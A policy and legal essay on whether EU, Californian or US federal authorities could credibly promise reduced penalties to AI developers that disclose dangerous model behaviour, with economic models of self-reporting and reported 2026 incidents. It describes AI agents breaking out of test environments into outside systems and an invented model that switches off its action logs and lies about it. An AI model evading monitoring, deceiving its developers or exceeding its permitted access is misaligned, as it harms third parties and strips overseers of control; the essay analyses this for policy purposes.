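# Which authorities could credibly grant leniency to AI developers for disclosing dangerous model behaviour

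## Three authorities and what leniency would mean

In law enforcement, leniency is a reduction or waiver of a penalty that an authority promises in advance to a firm that discloses its own violation. Competition authorities have relied on it for decades to uncover price-fixing, and US prosecutors offer something similar to companies that report their own crimes. Developers of advanced AI models now face a similar choice about whether to disclose dangerous model behaviour.

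Suppose a developer finds that one of its models behaved dangerously during a test or internal use, by entering a computer system without permission or hiding its actions from the staff who monitored it. Nobody outside the company knows. The developer can repair what it can and say nothing, tell a regulator that has the power to fine it, or tell a government body that has no such power and hope the news goes no further. Disclosure would help others, since rival developers may have models with the same flaw and officials cannot prepare for a danger they have never heard of. But the developer itself mostly stands to lose, because disclosure invites an investigation that might otherwise never have started, and staying silent has no consequences for it unless somebody talks.

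### Who would hear the disclosure

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. The Future of Life Institute's overview of the Act's enforcement explains that the Commission alone has these powers. The AI Office, which handles supervision, is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. The Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 88*, describes it as a "function" of the Commission. The Commission decides on fines. The rules apply to every "provider", meaning a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

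The Commission has only been able to punish AI developers since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note, says that the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The AI Office plans to start with "technical compliance dialogues" rather than fines, according to the European Commission's short explanation, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These are talks with providers about how they assess and reduce risk, and the Office had been holding them for a year before its new powers took effect.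 Developers therefore already have officials in Brussels they can confide in, but those officials' office can now also open a case against them.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. The act covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

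Developers, however, send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, rather than to the attorney general. That office cannot sue anyone, but it may pass reports to other state agencies, according to the text of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer in California would therefore report to one office and wait for another to decide whether to grant leniency.

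The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, cannot punish anybody. Its tasks, as listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are evaluating models, making voluntary agreements, helping industry write voluntary standards and coordinating with other agencies. The page uses the center's new official name, which fits an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, summed up the policy in 2025 as "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

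CAISI covers whichever developers sign an agreement with it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so even without any promise of leniency they already show CAISI some of the most dangerous things their models can do. This is some evidence that candour is easier without a penalty, but both sides set out to look for these capabilities, and sharing them is more comfortable than disclosing an unwanted failure. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part in the tests, so the information does not necessarily stay with CAISI.

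The centre is also small and unsettled. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, it has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved and that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to one of its offices. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

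A promise of leniency can be worth no more than the penalty it removes. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion, the maximum EU fine would be €900 million. The maximum penalty in California would be $1 million per violation, and CAISI cannot impose a penalty.

### What there is to forgive

Leniency presupposes a violation, and dangerous model behaviour is usually not one. The term covers any conduct or capability of a model that could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has broken a law. A model that deceives its developer has committed no offence, and neither, in most cases, has the developer that catches it. (If the model damages somebody else's computers, the developer may have to answer under other laws, but none of the three authorities enforces those laws through the powers described here.)

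The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 101* lists four grounds for fining a provider that acted intentionally or negligently: infringing the relevant provisions of the Act; withholding information that the Commission requested, or supplying false information; failing to carry out a measure that the Commission requested; and refusing access to a model for evaluation. The first ground comes closest to punishing the model's behaviour itself, since providers of the most advanced models have a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a model that runs out of control may be good evidence that its provider neglected that duty. But a provider that did this work competently and was still surprised by the model's behaviour may have infringed nothing.

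SB 53 is narrower. It requires a large frontier developer to write and publish a safety framework, a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The developer is liable if it breaks that framework, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation.

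Much dangerous behaviour also falls outside the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has already happened: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does), death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. If a model lies to its developer in such a test, the developer has no incident to report, however alarming the result.

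So a developer that followed its framework, told the truth and reported on time has nothing that needs forgiving. Leniency is for a developer that has itself done something wrong, such as reporting late, publishing a reassuring statement that it knew to be false, or continuing to use a model that its own rules required it to withdraw. This makes leniency an awkward fit, because officials most need to learn about the model's behaviour but can forgive mostly the developer's handling of it. Dangerous behaviour and mishandling often occur together, because a company that has mishandled a dangerous discovery has a second reason to hide it, and those are the cases in which leniency could bring out information that would otherwise stay inside the company. Smaller frontier developers in California must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them, so the attorney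 general has nothing under SB 53 to waive.

### Leniency and the notions near it

An invented case helps distinguish leniency from several things people confuse with it. Larkfield, a large frontier developer, uses an unreleased coding model internally. In March its engineers discover that the model has switched off the logs of its actions and told them that the logs are running. Larkfield's published framework commits it to withdraw any model that evades monitoring. A product launch is close, so the managers keep using the model for six more weeks before they retrain it, and they tell nobody. In June they start to wonder whether they should disclose what happened.

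The model's deception is the dangerous behaviour, while the violation is Larkfield's breach of its own framework during the six weeks. (The missing incident report is a further violation if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, but that can be left aside here.) Suppose a California court would ordinarily set the penalty for the breach at $800,000.

| Notion | What it would give Larkfield in June |
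|---|---|
| Leniency | Larkfield knows before it speaks that disclosure will cut the penalty by a stated amount, for example by half, to $400,000. |
| Immunity | This is leniency in full. Larkfield knows before it speaks that the penalty will be zero. |
| Mitigation | Larkfield discloses without a promise. Whoever sets the penalty may lower it afterwards, or may not. |
| Safe harbour | A rule might say that a developer commits no violation if it withdraws the model within two days. Larkfield took six weeks, so the rule does not help it. |
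| Confidentiality | The public does not see the report. The penalty is still $800,000. |
| No admission of fault | Larkfield can report the facts and still argue in court that it broke no rule. Investigators now know where to look. |

Leniency and mitigation can lead to the same penalty, but a developer knows about leniency before it discloses and learns of mitigation only afterwards. Larkfield has to decide in June, so a discount it learns about a year later cannot influence its decision. Existing law leaves some room for mitigation. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement, respect proportionality, and take account of the provider's commitments, including those in codes of practice. SB 53 ties the amount of the penalty to the severity of the violation. Neither provision mentions a firm's decision to come forward, so a developer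 could argue that its candour should count but could not cite explicit wording to support this.

SB 53 also contains real but modest safe harbours. A developer that includes the required information about a new model in a larger document, such as a system card (the technical report often published with a release), is "deemed in compliance" with the duty to publish it. The Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares its intention to follow that standard, and does so, has complied with the state's reporting rules. Both provisions reward a developer for doing the right thing at the time, so neither helps Larkfield, which did not and now regrets it.

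California has gone furthest on confidentiality. Incident reports are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, so a journalist or a competitor cannot obtain them through a request under that law. But the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks such as the loss of trade secrets. For Larkfield, the exemption would reduce the embarrassment and perhaps delay the lawsuits. Once another agency had the report, it would do little about collateral exposure, the adverse consequences of disclosure that the authority promising leniency does not control.

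### Where the idea comes from

Leniency developed in competition law as a response to cartels. Firms that secretly fix prices leave few traces, and the conspirators usually hold the best evidence. The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division began to offer leniency in 1978, to little effect. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first firm to confess before an investigation had begun, and applications rose steeply. The European Commission adopted leniency rules for cartels in 1996. These programmes work largely because they reward the first firm to confess, so each member of a cartel knows that another may confess before it does and leave it facing the full penalty. The Justice Department's criminal prosecutors have since extended the principle to companies that acted alone. A company that reports its own crime, cooperates and repairs what went wrong can expect credit for doing so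 and, in many cases, no prosecution.

An AI developer with a dangerous model is closer to the company that acted alone. It has no fellow conspirator who might confess first, so the race that makes cartel leniency work is largely missing. Any pressure to disclose comes from people who know the secret, above all the developer's own staff. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to stop employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from telling the attorney general, with reasonable cause, that the company has violated the Act, or to punish them for doing so. At Larkfield, those employees could well include the engineers who found the logs switched off, and any one of them could reach the attorney general before the managers decide whether to disclose.

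## What makes a promise of a reduced penalty credible

A developer with a violation to hide will take up an offer of leniency only if disclosure, on the terms offered, costs it less than silence probably would. It also has to believe that the authority will keep to those terms. An offer that meets both conditions passes four tests:

1. The authority holds a penalty that the developer fears.
2. The law allows the authority to reduce that penalty for a firm that comes forward.
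3. The authority can bind itself, and the officials who succeed it, to the reduction it promised.
4. The reduction covers enough of the developer's total exposure, including the part that the authority does not control.

### The developer's calculation

Whether a reduction covers enough is a matter of arithmetic. Let F be the fine, r the promised discount as a fraction of the fine, and L the collateral exposure. Let p be the chance that the violation comes to light anyway, and S any extra penalty for having concealed it. Disclosure costs the developer the discounted fine plus the collateral exposure, and it bears both for certain. Silence costs it the full fine, the collateral exposure and the extra penalty, but only if somebody finds out. A developer that cares only about money will disclose if

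(1 − r)F + L < p(F + L + S)

The risk of liability that a reduced penalty doesn't cover can be enough on its own to keep a company quiet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, describes companies suppressing the findings of their own investigations because those findings could become evidence of negligence. The evidence comes from cyber insurance, but according to the paper there is no reason to expect companies to behave better with AI.

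Suppose the developer whose maximum EU fine came to €900 million also has €300 million in collateral exposure, which immunity would not cover. Suppose too that the chance of discovery is one in five and that concealment carries no extra penalty. (All of these figures except the fine are invented.) The expected cost of silence is then 0.2 × €1,200 million, or €240 million, while disclosure under full immunity costs €300 million, so the developer would still do better to say nothing.

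| Change to the example | Expected cost of silence (€ million) | Cost of disclosure under immunity (€ million) | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 300 | Even 100% is too little |
| L falls to 150 for everyone | 210 | 150 | Above 93.3% |
| L falls to 150 only for developers that disclose | 240 | 150 | Above 90% |
| p rises to 0.5 | 600 | 300 | Above 66.7% |
| S rises to 900, doubling the fine for concealment | 420 | 300 | Above 86.7% |

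Halving the collateral exposure makes the offer worth taking if the discount is large enough. If the exposure falls for everyone, a 90 percent discount falls just short, because a developer that stays silent also risks smaller lawsuits. If the exposure is halved only for developers that disclose, they break even at 90 percent and gain from any larger discount. Protection from lawsuits is therefore more useful to an authority when companies must disclose to get it.

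A higher chance of discovery helps most. With the original figures, immunity works only if that chance exceeds 25 percent. A smaller fine raises that threshold. If F were €1 million and the collateral exposure remained at €300 million, the threshold would be 99.7 percent.

Nobody knows how likely dangerous model behaviour is to be discovered. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaviour by AI models, reports that Anthropic's first scan for incidents missed one of four. It also reports that data from Transluce, an outside research group, moved the date of the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. Outsiders sometimes find what developers have missed, which gives a developer some reason to disclose first. But a reduced penalty cannot persuade a developer to disclose behaviour that its own monitoring missed.

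### The economics of confessing

If there is no collateral exposure and no extra penalty for concealment, the condition simplifies to r > 1 − p, meaning the discount must exceed the chance of escaping discovery. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the discount must be more than 80 percent.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that an authority can reduce the penalty for offenders who confess without weakening deterrence. In its basic model, each person decides whether to commit a harmful act, and some would gain more from it than others. The authority examines people at random, and an examination always reveals whether they committed the act. Anyone who confesses pays a reduced penalty and is not examined. If the reduced penalty equals the full penalty multiplied by the chance of examination, an offender expects to pay the same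 amount whether or not they confess. The same people therefore commit the act as would without the reduced penalty, but the authority saves the cost of examining those who confess.

The basic model assumes that people are indifferent between losing €180 million for certain and running a one-in-five risk of losing €900 million. A developer that dislikes risk would confess for a smaller discount. The model also assumes that people know what they have done. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that real offenders often stay silent, and suggest that this may be because the discount is too small or because offenders underestimate the risk, do not realise that they have done anything wrong, or know that detection is unlikely. They mention in passing that an early report can reduce the harm, as when a company reports a toxic spill in time for others to contain it. For a dangerous AI model, that benefit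 could easily matter more than the savings on enforcement.

A company also decides how hard to look for violations, and penalties can discourage it from looking. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and each violation has a one-fifth chance of being detected, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the records it produces raise the chance of detection to one-half. The company now expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. If its liability is the same whether or not it monitors, it will not monitor, and a higher fine gives it more reason not to. The same arithmetic applies to logs of an AI model's actions if investigators can demand them.

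Arlen and Kraakman propose a high default penalty, with a lower one for companies that monitor properly, investigate what they find and report it. The gap between the two has to be wide. They criticised the US federal sentencing guidelines of the time because a large company that reported its crime, cooperated and accepted responsibility might earn a reduction of only 50 percent, so it would have reason to report only if its chance of getting caught was at least 50 percent. Their proposal depends on courts being able to tell good monitoring from bad, which is a lot to expect with AI models because monitoring methods are still changing.

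Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, studied cartels, where several firms break the law together and go on doing so. In their model, the authority first announces the full fine, the reduced fine, and how it will divide its staff between opening investigations and completing them. The firms then decide whether to collude and whether to confess. The best reduced fine in the model is zero. No firm confesses if leniency is available only before an investigation opens, because the firms judged the risk worth taking when they formed the cartel and nothing has since changed that assessment. An investigation raises the risk of punishment, which makes the offer attractive.

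American experience gives this some support. Applications to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division rose from about one a year to about one a month after a 1993 reform extended leniency to firms already under investigation. But the same reform introduced automatic immunity, so it is unclear which change contributed more to the increase. The result also applies only partly to AI. A model's dangerous behaviour usually surprises its developer, so the developer has new information to consider before any investigation begins. And if leniency prompts disclosure only after an investigation has begun, the warning may come too late to help other developers.

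### The temptation to punish after a confession

An authority may be willing to give up a fine to get information from a developer. Once the developer has disclosed it, the authority has both the information and the evidence for a fine, and may want to impose one after all to warn other companies and show that officials are not soft on the industry. A developer can foresee this. Economists call the authority's temptation to go back on its promise a commitment problem, and Motta and Polo set it aside by assuming that the authority can commit itself to the policy it announces.

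Even slight distrust can make an offer worthless. In the earlier case, where collateral exposure is €150 million for everyone, silence costs the developer €210 million in expectation and disclosure under immunity costs €150 million, so the offer is worth €60 million to it. If the developer sees a one in fifteen chance that the authority will impose the full €900 million after all, the expected cost of disclosure rises by €60 million, which cancels the benefit of the offer.

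Arlen and Kraakman are scornful of one possible way round the problem, in which the authority promises only not to use the developer's own information against it and remains free to punish on other evidence. It "strains credulity", they write, to suppose that firms will confess in the belief that the authorities will ignore what they know.

The US Justice Department once tried to punish a company after promising it leniency. Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company, had a conditional leniency agreement with the department's Antitrust Division over a cartel in parcel tanker shipping, but the department obtained an indictment against it in September 2006. The trial judge, Kauffman, dismissed the indictment in November 2007 in *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A., et al*. A note by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *U.S. District Court Dismisses Indictment Against Stolt-Nielsen* (2007), counted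 this as the second rebuff to the department's attempts to prosecute the company after granting it amnesty. The department decided in December 2007 not to appeal. In *Justice Department Will Not Appeal Stolt-Nielsen Decision* (2007), it said that it respected the court's role in finding that the company had not breached the agreement, and that Stolt-Nielsen was the only company the division had sought to remove from the leniency programme since 1978.

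One attempt in almost thirty years is a good record, and the agreement held up in court. But the company spent nearly fifteen months under indictment before it could rely on the promise. The dispute was also about whether Stolt-Nielsen had met the agreement's conditions, and an authority that regrets a conditional promise can always raise that question. A promise of leniency is therefore more credible when its conditions are few and clear.

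A promise of leniency is most credible when it is set out in a statute, because neither current officials nor their successors can withdraw it unless the legislature changes the law. Legislatures are slow, though, and may have other priorities. An authority can publish its own policy more quickly, but it can also rewrite that policy alone. The policy's credibility then depends largely on whether courts will protect a firm that confessed while the old version was in force.

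A contract gives one developer a specific promise that it can enforce, as Stolt-Nielsen did. But the developer must reveal enough to start negotiations before it has any protection. The contract also binds only the authority that signs it, and if an official promises more than the law permits, the promise may not be binding.

Reputation can support any of these devices. By 2007 the Antitrust Division credited cooperation from leniency applicants with scores of convictions and nearly $4 billion in criminal fines, so breaking its word would have put a valuable source of cases at risk. A new programme for AI developers would start without such a record and might build one slowly, since there are few large developers to confess. Arlen and Kraakman, writing about companies that threaten to discipline their staff, find that reputation works only if the relationship has no fixed end and others can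 check whether the threats were real. Their reasoning applies here too. If an authority grants leniency in secret, other developers cannot see that it kept its promise. It would have to publish at least the outcomes, perhaps without names, though even an anonymous account may be easy to trace in so small an industry.

### Whether leniency weakens deterrence

A developer that expects forgiveness may take less care to begin with. In Motta and Polo's model, leniency likewise lowers the expected cost of joining a cartel and can cause collusion that full fines would have prevented. They conclude that leniency is a second-best policy for authorities that cannot detect enough on their own, and that an authority with the resources to prevent cartels through full fines should not offer it. Emons (2020) is more pessimistic in *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion*,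 finding that leniency is ineffective and may even increase collusion when firms can choose how much to collude and are sufficiently patient.

The force of this objection depends on the size of the discount. At the break-even discount, a developer expects to lose as much by confessing as by staying silent, so it has no more reason to misbehave than before. In the example with €150 million of collateral exposure, a 93.3 percent discount leaves a fine of €60 million, and the developer expects to lose €210 million either way. Full immunity would reduce the loss from confessing to €150 million. The authority would give up €60 million of deterrence, but this may be worthwhile because a promise of no fine is simple and leaves little to dispute afterwards.

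Collateral exposure has some use, since a company granted immunity from the fine still faces other consequences. Arlen and Kraakman generally want companies that report to still pay a penalty that reflects the harm, but they accept that this is unnecessary where market losses already make the company bear the full cost. Nobody can assume that market losses will do this for AI, because a dangerous model may threaten people who have no dealings with its developer and no way to make it pay.

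The cartel results apply best to developers that profit from a continuing violation. A cartel makes money for as long as it lasts, and so may a developer that keeps a profitable model in service in breach of its own safety framework, as Larkfield did for six weeks. A developer that filed one report late gains little from the violation and is less likely to plan its conduct around future leniency.

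AI policy papers have started to recommend incentives of this sort. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better when they come with safe harbours or other incentives to report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further into the design. Companies that discover violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them could receive reduced penalties or immunity, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. (The paper calls these provisions safe harbours, but they amount to leniency.)

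The exclusions protect deterrence, but they also discourage the disclosures that companies have the strongest reasons to withhold. An authority could reasonably conclude that Larkfield's managers acted in bad faith, and if the company expects that conclusion, it will not come forward. "Bad faith" also gives lawyers one more condition to dispute.

### Where AI developers fit the model badly

The calculation assumes that the developer has committed a violation and knows it, but developers will often be unsure because the rules are new. Suppose the developer with €150 million of collateral exposure thinks there is only an even chance that a court would find a violation. The expected cost of silence falls from €210 million to €120 million, while disclosure under immunity still costs €150 million. Immunity then makes disclosure worthwhile only if the developer thinks a finding of violation is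 at least two-thirds likely. Vague rules therefore weaken leniency, because a company that doubts it broke them has less reason to accept the cost of disclosure.

An authority would weaken its promise of a reduced penalty by demanding an admission of guilt. Arlen and Kraakman make a similar objection to the sentencing guidelines: to earn the reduction, companies had to report promptly and accept responsibility, which could push them into pleading guilty before they had established whether anyone had broken the law. An authority for AI could accept a prompt account of the facts and decide later whether there was a violation, provided that it fixed the maximum penalty in advance.

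Candour may also bring rewards that the formula omits. A developer that sells itself as careful could gain the trust of customers, officials or its own staff by disclosing an incident before anyone asks. In the original example, with €300 million of collateral exposure, a gain worth more than €60 million would be enough to make immunity work. Some developers may need no leniency. Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of the incidents that *Deviant Machines* examines, although no authority had offered them leniency. That is weak evidence that leniency is unnecessary, since nobody knows how many incidents companies have kept to themselves. The rewards for candour also go mainly to companies that can show they handled a problem well, and to do that Larkfield would have to explain the six weeks.

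The formula also treats a company as a single decision-maker. At Larkfield, the managers who would decide whether to disclose are the ones who kept the model in use. They could lose their jobs if the company disclosed, even if disclosure saved it money, and leniency for the company would not protect them.

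## What developers must already report, and what leniency could add

EU and California law already require developers to disclose some dangerous model behaviour. Failing to file a required report is a violation that an authority could forgive. But the duty to report also makes leniency harder to defend, because leniency would reward developers for doing what they already had to do.

### The European duty

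Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models. They must track and document serious incidents and report what they know, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, a year before the AI Office had any power to compel compliance, as Lawfare notes.

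Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

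All of them require that the harm has happened. If a model tries to break into a hospital's computers and fails, its provider has no serious incident to report.

The Act does not define "undue delay" in days. For deadlines, providers look to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, gives the Code's deadlines for a first report.

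| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The five-day deadline matters most for the incidents of 2026, but it doesn't match the Act's definition of a serious incident. Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity, so a break-in counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms. A voluntary code cannot enlarge a statutory duty, so a provider could argue that it never had to report a break-in that did little damage.

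The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, and what the provider has done or recommends. The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then it must also supply a root cause analysis, including any failure of its own safeguards, and describe any related patterns it has noticed, such as near misses. A provider that reports honestly therefore gives the AI Office much of the evidence for a case that the provider neglected its duty to assess and reduce risk.

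The Commission has tried to make this easier to accept. Its reporting template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Code contains a similar statement. act legal compares this with the EU's rules on personal data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, but says it is still unclear whether the principle will hold in practice.

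Even if the statement holds, it does not lower a fine or stop the Commission from using the report to investigate. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a consultant's commentary (Hennis, 2026), fairly argues that the statement makes the consequences of reporting survivable but does not remove them.

### The Californian duty

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

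The bar for "catastrophic" is high. The law firm Goodwin says the term means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report needs only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. This is much less than the AI Office asks for, so a Californian report incriminates the developer less and is less useful to officials. Members of the public can also report incidents.

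Every three months, large frontier developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They may redact trade secrets and security details. The state could learn from these summaries about worrying behaviour that never became an incident, but only if the developer assessed it and chose to mention it.

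The deception category has no counterpart in Europe. Larkfield might have to report its deceptive coding model to California, but it would have to report it to the AI Office only if one of the harms in Article 3(49) followed. California's exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception. If a model deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as its hacking skill, the developer may still have to report it.

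Because the 15-day deadline runs from discovery, a developer that monitors its models poorly may never have to report. Arlen and Kraakman worry that penalties discourage companies from looking for violations, and the same concern applies to reporting duties.

### What developers reported in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally when the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the AI Office and then the public. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required this report but might not require one for future incidents.

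Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The next day, Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quoted officials as saying that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before going public. These briefings were not necessarily formal incident reports, and the officials did not say whether Anthropic had filed one.

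OpenAI did not formally report every incident to the AI Office. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and said that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. A week later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit vulnerabilities.

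Its agents had also taken over a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Hennis wrote on 8 September that OpenAI had reported this, but Euractiv wrote ten days later that it had not. Euractiv's account is more reliable because it is later and its reporter was questioning the Commission directly.

On Hennis's reading of the law, OpenAI did not have to report the agents' occupation of the website. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and the misuse of a dormant wiki is far from serious harm to property. RubyGems is harder to judge because the facts are in dispute. If OpenAI's version is right, there was probably no serious incident. If the researchers are right, there was an attempted attack, and whether it was a serious incident depends on what harm it did. Euractiv infers from the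 pattern that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly.

The Hugging Face intrusion, the best-known loss-of-control incident of the year, may have created a duty to report in the EU but not under California's SB 53. As far as is known, it killed or injured nobody, and it did nothing close to $1 billion of damage. It would count only under SB 53's deception category, which requires that the models used deceptive techniques to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring and that this showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

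### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's incidents all began in tests, so perhaps neither company owed the AI Office a report about them.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. The Act can apply to a model once a company has put it into service, but Scannell thinks it is a stretch to say that an agent that escaped during development had been put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) includes his remarks and the Commission's reply.

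That reply came from an anonymous official. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The platform operates worldwide, and the intrusion affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, publicly goes further in Reuters' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), where she maintains that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle.

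The Commission may also have a way round the problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The violation would then be the provider's own neglect, and it would matter less whether the escaped model was on the market. But this still assumes that the Act regulates internal research, which Scannell denies.

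Scannell's reading of the exemption is more natural, but the Commission has the better argument about its purpose, because an exemption for research presumably assumes that the research stays in the laboratory. Under the Commission's theory, though, the Act becomes enforceable only when an escape affects the EU market. The same containment failure would then, oddly, fall to the AI Office if the victim has European customers and be exempt if it has none. A developer may not know which applies until it has traced the damage, and by then the five days could be over.

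Whether the Commission can offer leniency depends on this dispute. If Scannell is right, a developer that does not report an escape from a test has not broken the Act, and the Commission has no penalty to waive. If the Commission is right, some developers may already have missed deadlines that they did not think applied to them.

### How the AI Office responded

On 31 July, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, one of the officials Foo quoted said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

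Published accounts differ on when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen confirmed the timing that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but did not name the recipients. More than 30 companies received requests of some kind, many of them about copyright. Providers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security, the access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

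The requests became linked with the incidents in October. On 9 October, Virkkunen said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By 12 October, she had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients (Inside IT, 2026, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*). Two days later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the cases as an investigation of the two companies. Euronews reported that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent its requests after judging those documents insufficient.

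The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November. Stanciuc dates similar requests to October. Most likely, the Commission sent a general round of requests on 24 August and a second round about the incidents in October, and the second round became public in November.

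Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

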